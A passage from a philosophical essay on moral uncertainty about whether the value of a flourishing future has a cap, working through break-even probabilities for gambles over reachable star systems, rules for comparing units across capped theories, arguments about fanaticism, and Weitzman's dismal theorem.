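This is consistent with the earlier proof that V(x)/x tends to zero, because V(x) grows roughly as x/ln x. Doubling the amount of good very nearly doubles its value at every large scale, but the small shortfalls add up over many doublings. At 10^22 stars, the average star is worth about 2% of the first, so the break-even probability is 5 × 10^-21, or 50 times the linear figure. A person with these credences is certain that value has a cap, but would still choose almost as someone certain of the linear view would in any gamble whose nonzero outcomes are all within a few orders of magnitude of each other.

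For a bounded average, however, the growth rate eventually falls to zero, because the good between x/2 and x adds at least (x/2) × S(x), and that addition must shrink to zero as V approaches a ceiling. But the fall can come very late. For the person who spreads credence evenly from 1 to 10^40, the growth rate is still 0.96 at x = 10^30 and 0.70 at 10^39, and reaches zero only at 10^40.

### What share of the best future a small utopia achieves

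MacAskill's scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a best feasible future. If the best feasible future has x = 10^22, the break-even probability equals a one-star utopia's value on this scale. With a = 1, for example, a one-star utopia achieves 1.9% of the best feasible value.

*No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, sets two thresholds on this scale. A future is "mostly-great" if it achieves at least 0.5 of the best feasible value, and "near-best", or a eutopia, if it achieves at least 0.9. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures come close to the best on that view, and fussy if only a narrow range do. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. That future may not include every reachable star, so x = 10^22 is a simplification.

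| Credences about the cap | Star systems for a mostly-great future | Star systems for a near-best future |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the linear view | 5 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^21 |
| Even over magnitudes, 1 to 10^40 | 4.9 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^21 |
| Power law, a = 1/2 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 8.1 × 10^21 |
| Power law, a = 1 | 6 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^19 |
| Doubling caps | 7 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^19 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 1 | 5 |

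Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. That corresponds to x = 5 × 10^11. With a = 1, the same society achieves 54%, so it is mostly-great. With a = 1/2, it achieves about 7 parts in a million. (These figures assume that every star system flourishes. Since x counts good, a galaxy full of mediocre lives would score much lower.)

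For a one-star utopia to be mostly-great, a person must be very sure that the cap is low. If they are certain that the cap is at least 1, then V(X) ≥ 1 + (t − 1) × S(t) for any t within reach. The utopia is mostly-great only if V(X) is at most 2, so their credence can be at most about 1 in 1,000 that the cap is above 1,000 star systems, and at most about 1 in 10^22 that it is beyond reach. Within the power-law family, a must be at least 2. For the utopia to be near-best, a must be at least 10, which means a credence of less than 1 in 1,000 that the cap is above 2.

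A weaker and more popular intuition is also very demanding. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports its authors' common-sense intuition that no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed utopia of about this size. For V to be consistent with this, V(X) can't be more than 1,000. This requires a credence of no more than 1 in 1,000 in caps above a million star systems, and no more than 1 in 10^19 in caps beyond reach. Even 99.99% confidence that the cap is low is far too little if the remaining credence is on caps beyond reach.

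Someone who holds the intuition firmly could coherently treat it as evidence about the cap and lower their credence in high caps until V matches it. But it is strange to treat an intuition about one gamble as grounds for odds of 10^19 to 1 on anything, particularly since *Beyond Existential Risk* itself expresses deep uncertainty about whether value has an upper bound.

### Slow growth without a ceiling, and very high caps

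Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside individual theories on which value grows without limit but ever more slowly, partly because these theories seem "strictly less plausible and fussier" than bounded theories on which growth also slows.

The claim about fussiness holds when we compare a theory with a capped copy of itself, but not for bounded and unbounded theories in general. Capping V below V(10^22) lowers the value of the best feasible future but not of smaller futures, so each smaller future achieves a larger share of the best. The person with 99% credence in a cap at 1, and the remaining 1% spread over doubling caps, has an unbounded average on which a one-star utopia achieves 58% of the best feasible value. On the bounded average that spreads credence evenly up to 10^40, the same utopia achieves 2.2 × 10^-22 of the best feasible value. If we treat these averages as theories of value, the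 bounded one is far fussier.

Moorhouse and MacAskill do recognise that a bounded theory can be fussy for this reason. According to Forethought, a theory that caps the value of the difference humanity makes may still be approximately linear in practice if the cap is extremely high. To avoid this, the theory needs a cap low enough for a civilisation to get fairly close to it with the resources in the accessible universe. (A cap on the value of the whole universe raises different problems.)

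How high a cap must be for the theory to resemble a linear view depends on how the theory approaches the cap. With a sharp corner, any cap at or above 10^22 makes the theory exactly linear over reachable stars. With the smooth curve cx/(c + x), the local growth rate is c/(c + x). At x = 10^22, the reachable amount of good, this rate is 0.5 if the cap is also 10^22, 0.91 if the cap is ten times as high, and 0.99 if it is a hundred times as high. The break-even probability is less sensitive, and is already 2 × 10^-22 with a smooth cap at 10^22.

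They also think very high caps are poorly motivated, because a theory with such a cap no longer fits the intuition about common-sense utopia that made a cap attractive. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the cap has to fall within a fairly narrow range if most futures that avoid catastrophe are to be close to the best. It has to be low enough for those futures to approach it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already, or there would be little left to gain by surviving.

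This is a good reason for someone who is certain of one theory to prefer a low cap to a high one, but it helps much less for someone who averages over theories. A person who accepts the argument might put 99% of their credence on caps in the narrow range and leave 1% for caps beyond reach, because the motivation for low caps could be mistaken. That 1% makes the reachable universe worth at least 10^20, and the caps in the narrow range hardly matter for the one-star gamble. The high caps have this effect even if they are implausible, provided that the first star system is worth the same amount on every theory.

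### Reading credences off a value function

So far we have started with credences about the cap and worked out V. The process also works in reverse. Any continuous, concave value function that starts at zero with a slope of 1, and whose slope eventually falls towards zero, equals an average over theories with hard caps. This is true of curves with corners as well as smooth ones.

To prove this, let S(t) be the slope of the value function at t, or the slope just to the right of t if there is a corner there. Because the function is concave, S never increases. It starts at 1 and ends at 0, so it has all the properties of a tail, and some set of credences about the cap has S as its tail. The average over those credences is the integral of S from 0 to x, which equals the value function at x because that function starts at zero.

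The credence that the cap lies between two points equals the drop in the average's slope between them. If the average is ln(1 + x), its slope falls from 10% at x = 9 to 1% at x = 99, so the credence in a cap between 9 and 99 is 9%. A sharp corner in the curve means that a single cap has positive credence. If the slope levels off at a positive number q instead of falling to zero, q is the credence in the linear view.

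Theories with smooth caps are also averages over hard caps. The curve cx/(c + x) has slope (c/(c + x))². Someone certain of this curve with a ceiling of 1,000 therefore makes the same choices as someone who averages over hard caps with a median of about 414, a mean of 1,000, and a 25% chance that the cap is above 1,000.

Economists have long used the same fact to compare risks. Gollier and Kimball (2017), in *New Methods in the Classical Economics of Uncertainty*, describe the functions min(x, θ) as a basis for the increasing concave functions on an interval, meaning that averages of them produce all the others. To show that every risk-averse person prefers one lottery to another, it is enough to check that a person with utility function min(x, θ) has that preference for every θ.

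Someone who is unsure about the cap can make some choices without deciding how likely each cap is. For example, five flourishing star systems for certain are at least as good as a coin toss between ten and none, wherever the cap lies. With a cap at c, the certain five are worth min(5, c) and the coin toss is worth half of min(10, c), which is never more. Other choices do depend on the person's credences. One star system for certain is better than a 1 in 1,000 chance of all 10^22 if the cap is below 1,000, but worse if the cap is above 1,000.

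The average's initial slope must be finite. The square root of x is infinitely steep at zero, so it can't be an average of theories on which the first small amount of good has value equal to its size. The similar curve 2√(1 + x) − 2 has an initial slope of 1, and its tail is 1/√(1 + t).

The matching tail is also a way to test how plausible a slowly growing value function is. Someone who values good as ln(1 + x) has a moderate-sounding break-even probability of about 1.4%, but they choose as if they had a credence of only 1 in 10^22 that the cap lies beyond the reachable stars. For 2√(1 + x) − 2, the corresponding credence is 1 in 10^11. Someone who raised that credence to 1 in 100 would have a break-even probability no higher than 10^-20.

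## Which unit the theories have in common

All of these break-even probabilities assume that the first flourishing star system is worth the same on every theory, wherever the cap lies. Preferences between gambles can't establish that, because they leave each theory's unit of value arbitrary. Someone who averages over theories has to decide how many units on one theory equal one unit on another, and this decision can change the break-even probability by a factor of 10^20.

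Riedener (2021) writes in *Uncertain Values* that a comparison between two theories has to state that the difference in value between two outcomes on one theory is some number of times as great as the difference between two outcomes on the other. Many philosophers doubt that such statements mean anything. Riedener cites Edward Gracely, who calls them "essentially meaningless", and John Broome, who thinks that for most theories no sensible average exists. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens averaging incomparable theories to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Its example is a theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only virtue does. Neither theory includes a rate for trading happiness against virtue, so neither offers a starting point for comparing the two theories.

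There is more hope of finding a common unit for theories that differ only in their caps, because they all value the same thing. But their units can still be matched in several plausible ways, and these lead to very different choices.

Let w(c) be the value, in common units, of the first star system on the theory with its cap at c. (An empty future has value 0 on every theory, and no cap is below 1.) The mixture is then:

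V(x) = E[w(C) × min(x, C)]

Its ceiling is now E[w(C) × C] instead of the expected cap.

A theory's credence and exchange rate affect V only through their product. Doubling a theory's exchange rate therefore has the same effect on every choice as doubling its credence relative to the others. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the mixture is a weighted sum but does not determine the weights.

### Matching the first star, or matching the ceiling

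Setting w(c) = 1 for every cap gives the results derived so far. Call this the first-star rule. If the theories instead agree on how good things can get, then w(c) = 1/c, and every theory's value rises from 0 to 1. Under this ceiling rule, the mixture is:

V(x) = E[min(x/C, 1)]

V can never exceed 1, however heavy the tail is. The first star system is worth the average of 1/C. For a power-law tail t^(-a), the cap has density a × t^(-a-1) above 1, so:

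V(1) = ∫₁^∞ a × t^(-a-2) dt = a/(a + 1)

When a = 1, the first star system is worth 1/2 and all 10^22 together are worth almost exactly 1. The break-even probability is 50%, compared with 1.9% under the first-star rule.

The change is much larger for the person who spreads credence evenly over orders of magnitude from 1 to 10^40. The average of 1/C is 1/(40 ln 10), or about 0.011. The reachable universe is worth about 0.56, of which 0.55 comes from theories whose caps lie within it. The break-even probability is therefore about 2%, up from about 2 × 10^-22.

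Choices depend on each theory's credence multiplied by its exchange rate, so we can also describe the ceiling rule as a change of credences. Dividing each theory's weight by its cap turns a power law with exponent a into one with exponent a + 1. A person with a = 1 who uses the ceiling rule therefore makes the same choices as a person with a = 2 who uses the first-star rule. Similarly, the person who can't name the cap's order of magnitude and uses the ceiling rule makes the same choices about reachable stars as a person with a = 1 who uses the first-star rule.

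The mixture is guaranteed to have a ceiling, whatever the person's credences, only if w(c) falls at least as fast as 1/c. If it doesn't, w(c) × c has no upper limit, so we can find one cap for which it is at least 2, another for which it is at least 4, another for which it is at least 8, and so on. Someone who gives these caps credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has a mixture whose ceiling is at least 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

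The ceiling rule cannot be applied directly to the linear view, because that view has no ceiling to match. If we treat the linear view as the limit of higher and higher caps, its exchange rate is zero. Someone with 99% credence in the linear view and 1% in a cap at one star system would then choose as if they were certain of the cap.

### Matching the best feasible future

One way to include the linear view is to make the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future the same in every theory. If that future has x = X, where X is the reachable 10^22, then w(c) = 1/min(c, X). We call this the best-future rule.

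Under the best-future rule, the reachable universe is worth 1 on every theory, so a person's break-even probability equals V(1), the average of 1/min(C, X). Since 1/min(c, X) is the break-even probability of the theory with its cap at c, the person's break-even probability is the credence-weighted average of the theories' break-even probabilities. Under the first-star rule, it is their credence-weighted harmonic mean, and very small values dominate a harmonic mean. Someone with 99% credence in a cap at one star and 1% in the linear view has a break-even probability of 99% under the best-future rule and 10^-20 under the first-star rule.

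Under the best-future rule, V still has no upper bound whenever the expected cap is infinite, because every theory whose cap lies beyond X gets the same exchange rate, 1/X. With a = 1, V(x) = 1 + ln(x/X)/X for x above X, so doubling the value of the reachable universe would take a number of stars with about 4 × 10^21 digits. The person is still fanatical by the definition, but V grows so slowly that no prize whose size anyone could write out in digits would tempt them to risk much.

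A drawback of the best-future rule is that a little credence in low caps can settle the choice, just as a little credence in high caps can under the first-star rule. For someone with 10% credence in a cap at one star and 90% in the linear view, the break-even probability is 10%. Under the best-future rule, they should refuse to trade one star system for a 9% chance of all of them, even though they are 90% sure that the gamble is 9 × 10^20 times as good.

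### Equal variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue for a more elaborate proposal, which gives every theory the same variance so that none is higher-stakes than another in general. Variance measures how widely a theory's values are spread over a reference distribution of options. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.

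Let Y be an amount of good drawn from the reference distribution. We have to divide each capped theory's values by their standard deviation, so w(c) = 1/sd(min(Y, c)).

If Y has finite variance, this rule can't restore a ceiling. The variance of any quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. Capping two numbers at c never moves them further apart, so the variance of min(Y, c) can't exceed the variance of Y, and a lower cap can't have a larger variance than a higher one. As c rises, w(c) therefore falls, but it settles at 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of Y. If V₁ is the mixture under the first-star rule and V₄ the mixture under equal variance, then for every x:

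V₁(x)/σ ≤ V₄(x) ≤ w(1) × V₁(x)

If the reference distribution gives some probability to less than one star system, w(1) is finite, so the two mixtures are either both bounded or both unbounded. Every distribution over reachable outcomes has finite variance, because x can't exceed 10^22.

A reference distribution that also covers unreachable outcomes could have infinite variance, and then w(c) does fall to zero. For example, if the chance that Y exceeds t shrinks like t^(-b), with b below 2, then w(c) falls roughly like c^(b/2 − 1), and a power-law mixture has a ceiling if a is greater than b/2. But the linear view then gets an exchange rate of zero again. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a similar argument. From a position of ignorance about what the world is like, unbounded views would be best served by having most of their influence in worlds where someone could create far more value than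 is possible here, so they should have very little influence in this one.

The practical effect of equal variance depends on the reference distribution. If it is a coin toss between nothing and one star system, every theory has the same variance, which gives the first-star rule. If it is a coin toss between nothing and all 10^22 star systems, the standard deviation is half of min(c, X), which gives the best-future rule. The last column of the table uses a distribution between these extremes, with a half chance of nothing and a half chance of an amount of good spread evenly over orders of magnitude from 1 to 10^22.

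| Credences about the cap | Same first star | Same ceiling | Same best future | Same variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Power law, a = 1 | 1.9% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Doubling caps | 1.4% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Power law, a = 1/2 | 5 × 10^-12 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Even over magnitudes, 1 to 10^40 | 2.2 × 10^-22 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.27% |
| 99% cap at 1, 1% linear | 10^-20 | 100% | 99% | 93% |

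These are break-even probabilities for one star system against all 10^22. Under the first-star rule they span more than 21 orders of magnitude, while under every other rule they all exceed 0.1%. Someone deciding whether to take a long shot therefore learns more from settling the exchange rate than from refining their credences about the cap.

### Whether a distant cap changes what one star is worth

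The main argument for the first-star rule is that learning that value levels off later than we thought doesn't seem to make a flourishing star system less valuable. Under the ceiling rule, someone who raises their estimate of the cap from a thousand to a million has to conclude that the first star system matters a thousandth as much as they had believed.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give several examples that support this. They argue that when two moral views differ on a single issue, it is natural to treat the stakes as the same on everything else. For example, one utilitarian theory might count only humans, while another also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. If we rescale the theories so that this world is worth 100 on both, the 100 humans are worth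 only 20 on the theory that includes animals. But someone who starts caring about animals doesn't have to care less about people. Similarly, raising a cap adds value to stars beyond the old cap, with no apparent reason to take value away from the others.

In the opposite case, their character Meursault gradually loses his moral beliefs, deciding first that art has no value, then that other people don't matter, and finally that his own happiness doesn't either. Less and less seems to be at stake for him. But if every theory must have the same overall spread of value, then each time he drops one value the remaining ones have to grow to compensate, until at the last step everything suddenly becomes worthless. Someone whose estimate of the cap keeps falling is in the same position under the ceiling rule, because the total value at stake stays at 1 however low the cap gets.

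The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) uses the same intuition to argue for fanaticism in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*. He imagines someone who has 50% credence that value is bounded and faces three options. The first yields 50,000 units of value if value is bounded, the second yields 10 billion units if it is unbounded, and the third gives a 1 in 10^100 chance of infinite value if it is unbounded. The second seems better than the first, because a bound shouldn't affect how much we care about a fixed quantity of value. The third is better than the second on the unbounded view, which is the only view on which either yields any value. By transitivity, the tiny chance of infinite value is better than the 50,000 units.

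In a comment the next day, Michael O'Connor objected that the argument treats value as something we can count, like apples. He argued that we judge the importance of an action or the excellence of a life, and that two apples and two pears don't add up to four of anything until someone stipulates a unit. Even if numbers can represent each theory's values, he saw no reason to think that different theories' numbers share a scale.

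The first half of O'Connor's objection is too strong. The numbers come from rankings of gambles, not from counting, and he would need to explain why someone couldn't rank gambles this way. His doubt about a common scale is harder to answer, because anyone who writes "50,000 units" and "10 billion units" has already assumed one.

Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument needs no common units, only the judgement that a modest good on one theory is less important than a clearly greater good on another. The example compares 10,000 happy people if value is bounded with 10 trillion people if it is unbounded. (The reply has "suffering people", presumably a slip for happy ones.) That judgement is still a claim about exchange rates, but a much weaker one than the first-star rule. It holds unless a happy person counts for at least a billion times as much on the bounded view as on the unbounded one.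 If someone thinks the ratio might be that high, we can replace 10 trillion with a larger number, and some number is large enough for any positive exchange rate.

This makes the argument strong against a person who gives credence to an unbounded view, but it doesn't work against someone who is sure that value has a cap. On each of their theories, larger prizes stop being better at some point. Extending the argument requires theories with higher and higher caps, and the exchange rates on those theories can all be positive while falling towards zero. Under the ceiling rule, the rates fall just fast enough to keep the average at or below 1. An unbounded average requires the stronger claim that a star system keeps a decent share of its value however high the cap is.

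### Where the theories agree

That stronger claim is easiest to defend when value rises at a constant rate up to the cap and then stops. Theories with caps at 1,000 and at a million star systems rank gambles in the same way if every possible outcome is below 1,000, so we get the same exchange rate between their units wherever in that range we match them.

Agreement of this kind does not always give a single exchange rate between two theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe Annie and Betty, who will each live nine more years if someone saves them. A utilitarian counts this as 9 units for each person. Suppose a prioritarian, who gives more weight to people who have had less, takes the square root of each person's lifetime. If Annie and Betty are both 16, saving each of them adds √25 − √16 = 1. If they are both 64, it adds √73 − √64, or about 0.54. In both cases the two theories agree that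 saving the second person adds as much as saving the first. If we match the theories on that basis, one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

Smooth caps have the same problem. On the curve cx/(c + x), the next star system is worth (c/(c + x))². Theories with caps at 1,000 and a million agree about the first bit of good. But when there are already 1,000 star systems, the next one is worth 0.25 on the theory with the lower cap and 0.998 on the other. Matching the theories there instead of at the start would give the theory with the lower cap four times as much weight. Matching them at a million star systems would give it about 250,000 times as much.

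Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss an extreme version of this choice. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism by the average. If we match the two theories on worlds with one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real choice about population, even for someone who is much more confident in average utilitarianism. Average utilitarianism determines almost all of them if we instead match the theories on worlds with 10^100 people. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that there is a non-arbitrary population size at which to match them.

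For caps, an empty future is the least arbitrary place to start, but whether it is the right place depends on why value levels off. Suppose someone thinks that each flourishing life matters equally until there are enough of them, and is unsure how many are enough. The first-star rule then fits well, since the theories share an account of what makes a life valuable. Now suppose someone thinks what matters is that every worthwhile way of living is realised somewhere, and is unsure whether this would take a thousand star systems or a million. The complete set is equally valuable either way, and each star system contributes a smaller part of that value if more are needed, so this person has good reason to use the ceiling rule.

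MacAskill and colleagues allow for this kind of difference with what they call amplified theories, which rank all options the same way but differ in how much is at stake. Their character Sophie used to value her family and friends more than strangers, and now values everyone equally. She might have decided that her family matters only as much as she had thought strangers did, or that strangers matter as much as she had thought her family did. Both changes lead to the same ranking, but more is at stake after the second. Her reason for valuing people distinguishes the two changes. Likewise, a person's reason for accepting a cap can determine what the first star is worth, even though it doesn't affect how any single theory ranks gambles.

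### How a discovery in astronomy could change the exchange rate

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin their treatment of moral uncertainty with the best-future rule. They consider equal credence in three utilitarian views: one unbounded, one bounded above and below, and one bounded only above. A common-sense utopia achieves 0.0001 of the best feasible value on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the other two. The average is about 0.53, so a guaranteed utopia is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

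They call this choice of units "entirely arbitrary" and argue that it is implausible because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using the best-future rule would then have given unbounded views less than a billionth of their previous weight in choices whose effects were already known.

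This has a strange consequence. Suppose a person has half their credence in the view that value is capped at one star system and half in the linear view, and believes that 10^13 star systems are within reach. They can choose one star system for certain or a 90% chance of 10^13. In the theories' common units, the gamble is worse by 0.1 if the cap is right and better by about 0.9 if the linear view is right, so they take it. Then they learn that 10^22 star systems are within reach. Neither option has changed, but the gain on the linear view is now only about 9 × 10^-10, so they refuse the gamble.

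This is a strong objection to the best-future rule. It doesn't affect the first-star rule or the ceiling rule, since neither refers to the size of the universe. It also doesn't affect equal variance if the reference distribution stays fixed when the person learns more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend keeping it fixed for a similar reason, and propose using the credences about possible options that a person has before seeing any evidence.

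Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to compare the three views in pairs. Suffering counts in the same way on the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, so it is plausibly equally bad on both. The two bounded views have the same upper bound, so the gap between zero and that bound is plausibly the same size on both. Linking the two comparisons puts all three views on one scale, where the stakes are highest on the unbounded view.

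The method can also give an exchange rate between caps if every theory counts suffering without limit. Suppose a given amount of suffering is equally bad on every theory, and one flourishing star system would make up for it when there is no other good. The first star system then has the same value on all of them. Under the ceiling rule, the same amount of suffering would have to cancel out each theory's entire ceiling, whether reaching it takes ten star systems or 10^20. Someone whose cap represents a complete set of ways of living might accept this, but it would be odd to believe of lives that each matter on their own.

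Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the stakes with a choice between two options. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Under the best-future rule, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction, mainly because the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000 on the view that is bounded only above. With equal variance, the safe option is slightly better. With the pairwise comparisons, the ambitious option is much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusions, but they suggest that unbounded views should have more influence than bounded ones on choices between options that are all better than extinction.

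### Whether theories deserve an equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend equal variance with a "principle of equal say", which holds that two theories with the same credence should have the same influence over what a person does. In one argument, they treat a theory's values for a finite set of options as a point in space. A theory that is indifferent between all the options has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest indifferent theory. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal influence means equal variance. Other measures of distance support other rules, including one that equalizes the gap between the best and worst options across theories.

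They reject that last rule because it gives too much influence to theories that sort options into two classes. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory on which value is bounded at ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. If the gap between best and worst is the same on both theories, she must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. A cap at one star system also sorts futures into two classes, those with at least one flourishing star system and those with none (apart from futures with a fraction of one). This is why the cap dominates under the best-future rule. Equal variance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For the person with 10% credence in that cap and 90% in the linear view, the reference distribution used in the table lowers the break-even probability from 10% to 1.5%.

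Baker objects that normalising theories in this way ignores real differences in what is at stake. Someone might have equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a religion modelled on a character in *The Big Lebowski* that mainly teaches people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should put far more time and money into helping others than into bowling. But normalising the theories this way gives Dudeism as much weight as Singer's view. Baker concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness can't both be sensitive to high stakes and avoid fanaticism.

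Part of this is overstated, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise variance across all the decisions a person might face, rather than within each one. Equalising within each decision leads to cycles, in which a person should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Equalising across decisions also lets a particular decision matter more on one theory than on another, as a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. But it still doesn't let a theory have low stakes across all decisions, as Dudeism seems to.

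Their best reply is that normalisation need not describe how theories really compare. They consider the objection that some theories have higher stakes and that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on the true comparison. But they think normalisation could still stop theories with tiny credence and enormous stakes from controlling every decision, and could supply a common scale for theories that lack one.

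Neither purpose gives much support to equal variance for uncertain caps. If the theories differ only in their caps, they probably have a common scale already. Equal variance also gives limited protection against fanaticism, because it leaves the average unbounded whenever the first-star rule does, unless the reference distribution has infinite variance. It does raise the break-even probabilities to moderate levels, but someone who adopts it for this reason is overriding stakes that they believe are real. MacAskill and colleagues use an example from physics to argue against doing this. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists did the calculations, this possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but that was no reason to pretend that the end of the world would be less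 bad.

They reserve equal variance for theories that can't be compared, and even there the case for it is unsettled. In the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord writes that their joint search for a principled way to normalise each theory failed "in a certain sense".

### Being unsure about the exchange rate

A person might reasonably have credence in more than one of these rules. Suppose the person who spreads credence evenly from 1 to 10^40 has 90% credence in the ceiling rule and 10% in the first-star rule. If both rules give the first star system the value 1 on the theory whose cap is 1, the average exchange rate is w(c) = 0.9/c + 0.1. The break-even probability is then about 2.4 × 10^-22, almost as low as if they were certain of the first-star rule.

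We could instead have both rules agree about the theory whose cap is 10^40. Under the first-star rule, the first star system is then worth 10^-40 on every theory, so that rule contributes almost nothing, and the break-even probability is 1.9%. To average over exchange rates, the person needs another exchange rate between the rules, which raises the same question again.

The regress stops if there is a scale of value that doesn't depend on any particular theory. MacAskill and colleagues defend such a scale by analogy with physics, where two theories can disagree about how much mass an object has because mass is a real quantity, not just a feature of each theory. On this view, the value of the first star system if the cap is at 10^20 is another moral fact, and a person who is unsure of it can use its expected value. If they have at least 10% credence that the first star system is worth one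 unit on this scale, however high the cap is, then w(c) never falls below 0.1. The ceiling of V is then infinite whenever the expected cap is infinite, even if they are 90% sure of the ceiling rule.

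## What credence about the cap should look like

Whether the expected cap is infinite depends on how quickly a person's credence falls as caps get higher. Nobody has observed a cap on value, so we can't estimate that rate from past cases. We can rely only on general ideas about how to spread credence under ignorance and on the moral intuitions that made a cap attractive.

We can sort caps by order of magnitude to see how fast credence must fall. Let p₀ be the credence that the cap lies between 1 and 10 star systems, p₁ the credence that it lies between 10 and 100, and so on. The expected cap is then at least p₀ + 10p₁ + 100p₂ + … and at most ten times that sum. If credence falls by a constant factor from each range to the next, that factor must be greater than ten for the expected cap to be finite.

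That is a steep decline. Someone who only halves their credence at each step has a tail that is roughly a power law with a = 0.3, so their expected cap is infinite. Their break-even probability for one star against all 10^22 reachable stars is about 3 × 10^-16. They may still feel that they are dismissing high caps quickly, because their median cap is 10 and they give caps above 10^22 stars about one chance in 4 million.

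### Ignorance of scale

Nobody can spread credence about the cap evenly over infinitely many orders of magnitude, because the total would be infinite if each got the same positive credence and zero if each got none. This is a problem for someone who has no idea how high the cap is and so might want to treat all orders of magnitude alike. One argument for treating them alike is that credences shouldn't depend on whether we count good in star systems or in galaxies.

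Someone who doesn't know the scale of the cap could spread credence evenly across orders of magnitude up to some highest cap, 10^N. The expected cap, which is the ceiling of V, is then finite, at about 10^N/(2.3N). But raising N by one raises it nearly tenfold, and they have no basis for choosing N. They could instead set no highest cap and let credence decline as caps get higher, but the expected cap is infinite if credence falls by a constant factor of ten or less per order of magnitude. The choice may matter little for decisions about reachable stars, since the person who spread credence evenly up to 10^40 had a bounded average and still chose almost as the linear view recommends.

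Complete ignorance can also be represented in more than one way, and the choice can change the odds a person demands by a factor of about 10^20. A theory with its cap at c has a break-even probability of 1/c when the prize is larger than c. Suppose someone has no idea what the right break-even probability is and so spreads their credence evenly between 0 and 1. The cap is above t exactly when the break-even probability is below 1/t, so S(t) = 1/t. This is the power law with a = 1, on which one star system is worth 1.9% of the reachable universe.

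### Doubt about the spread of one's own credences

A person who starts with a thin tail can end up with a fat one if they are unsure how thin it should be. Suppose that if they knew the rate r, they would use the exponential tail e^(−rt) as their credence that the cap exceeds t. With r = 1/10, the expected cap is 10, and their credence that it exceeds 1,000 is about 4 × 10^-44.

Now suppose they are unsure about r, and their credences about it follow a gamma distribution with shape k and a second parameter β. (This is a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with mean k/β.) Averaging the exponential tail over r gives:

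S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) × β^k r^(k−1) e^(−βr)/Γ(k) dr = (β/(β + t))^k

Here Γ(k) is the constant that makes the credences about r add up to 1. The exponential has become a power law. If k = 1 and β = 10, the average rate is still 1/10, but the credence that the cap lies above 1,000 is now about 1%. The expected cap is β/(k − 1) if k is above 1, and infinite if k is 1 or less. With k = 1 and β = 1, the tail is 1/(1 + t) and V is the logarithmic function ln(1 + x).

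This is a good argument for fatter tails than we would otherwise choose, but a weak one for an infinite expected cap. For a given r the expected cap is 1/r, so the overall expected cap is the average of 1/r. That average is infinite only if the person gives enough credence to rates near zero, which amounts to already having a heavy-tailed credence about the scale. The argument doesn't establish whether they should have that credence.

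Doubt about how many orders of magnitude are plausible has a much stronger effect. Suppose the natural logarithm of the cap follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The median cap is 1 and the expected cap is e^(s²/2), which is about 270,000 for s = 5, 5 × 10^21 for s = 10 and 7 × 10^86 for s = 20. A credence of one in a thousand in s = 20 puts the expected cap above 10^83. For the expected cap to be finite, credence in large values of s must shrink faster than e^(s²/2) grows. Statisticians who want to favour no particular scale usually let that credence shrink only as a power of s, which makes the expected cap infinite.

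### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument of this kind is about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asks how much consumption a society should give up today to guarantee one more unit in about two centuries. The answer depends on how poor climate damage might leave people by then, since an extra unit is worth more to the poor.

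Let consumption be 1 today and z in the future, after subtracting climate damage. An extra unit in the future is worth z^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, it is worth 10,000 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a hundredth of today's level. If ln z follows a bell curve with a known spread, the average of z^(−η) is finite. Weitzman supposes that people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, starting from credences that favour no scale over any other. Their credences about ln z then follow a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same as a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. The average is infinite however many observations they have, because the probability that ln z falls by y shrinks only as a power of y, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with y.

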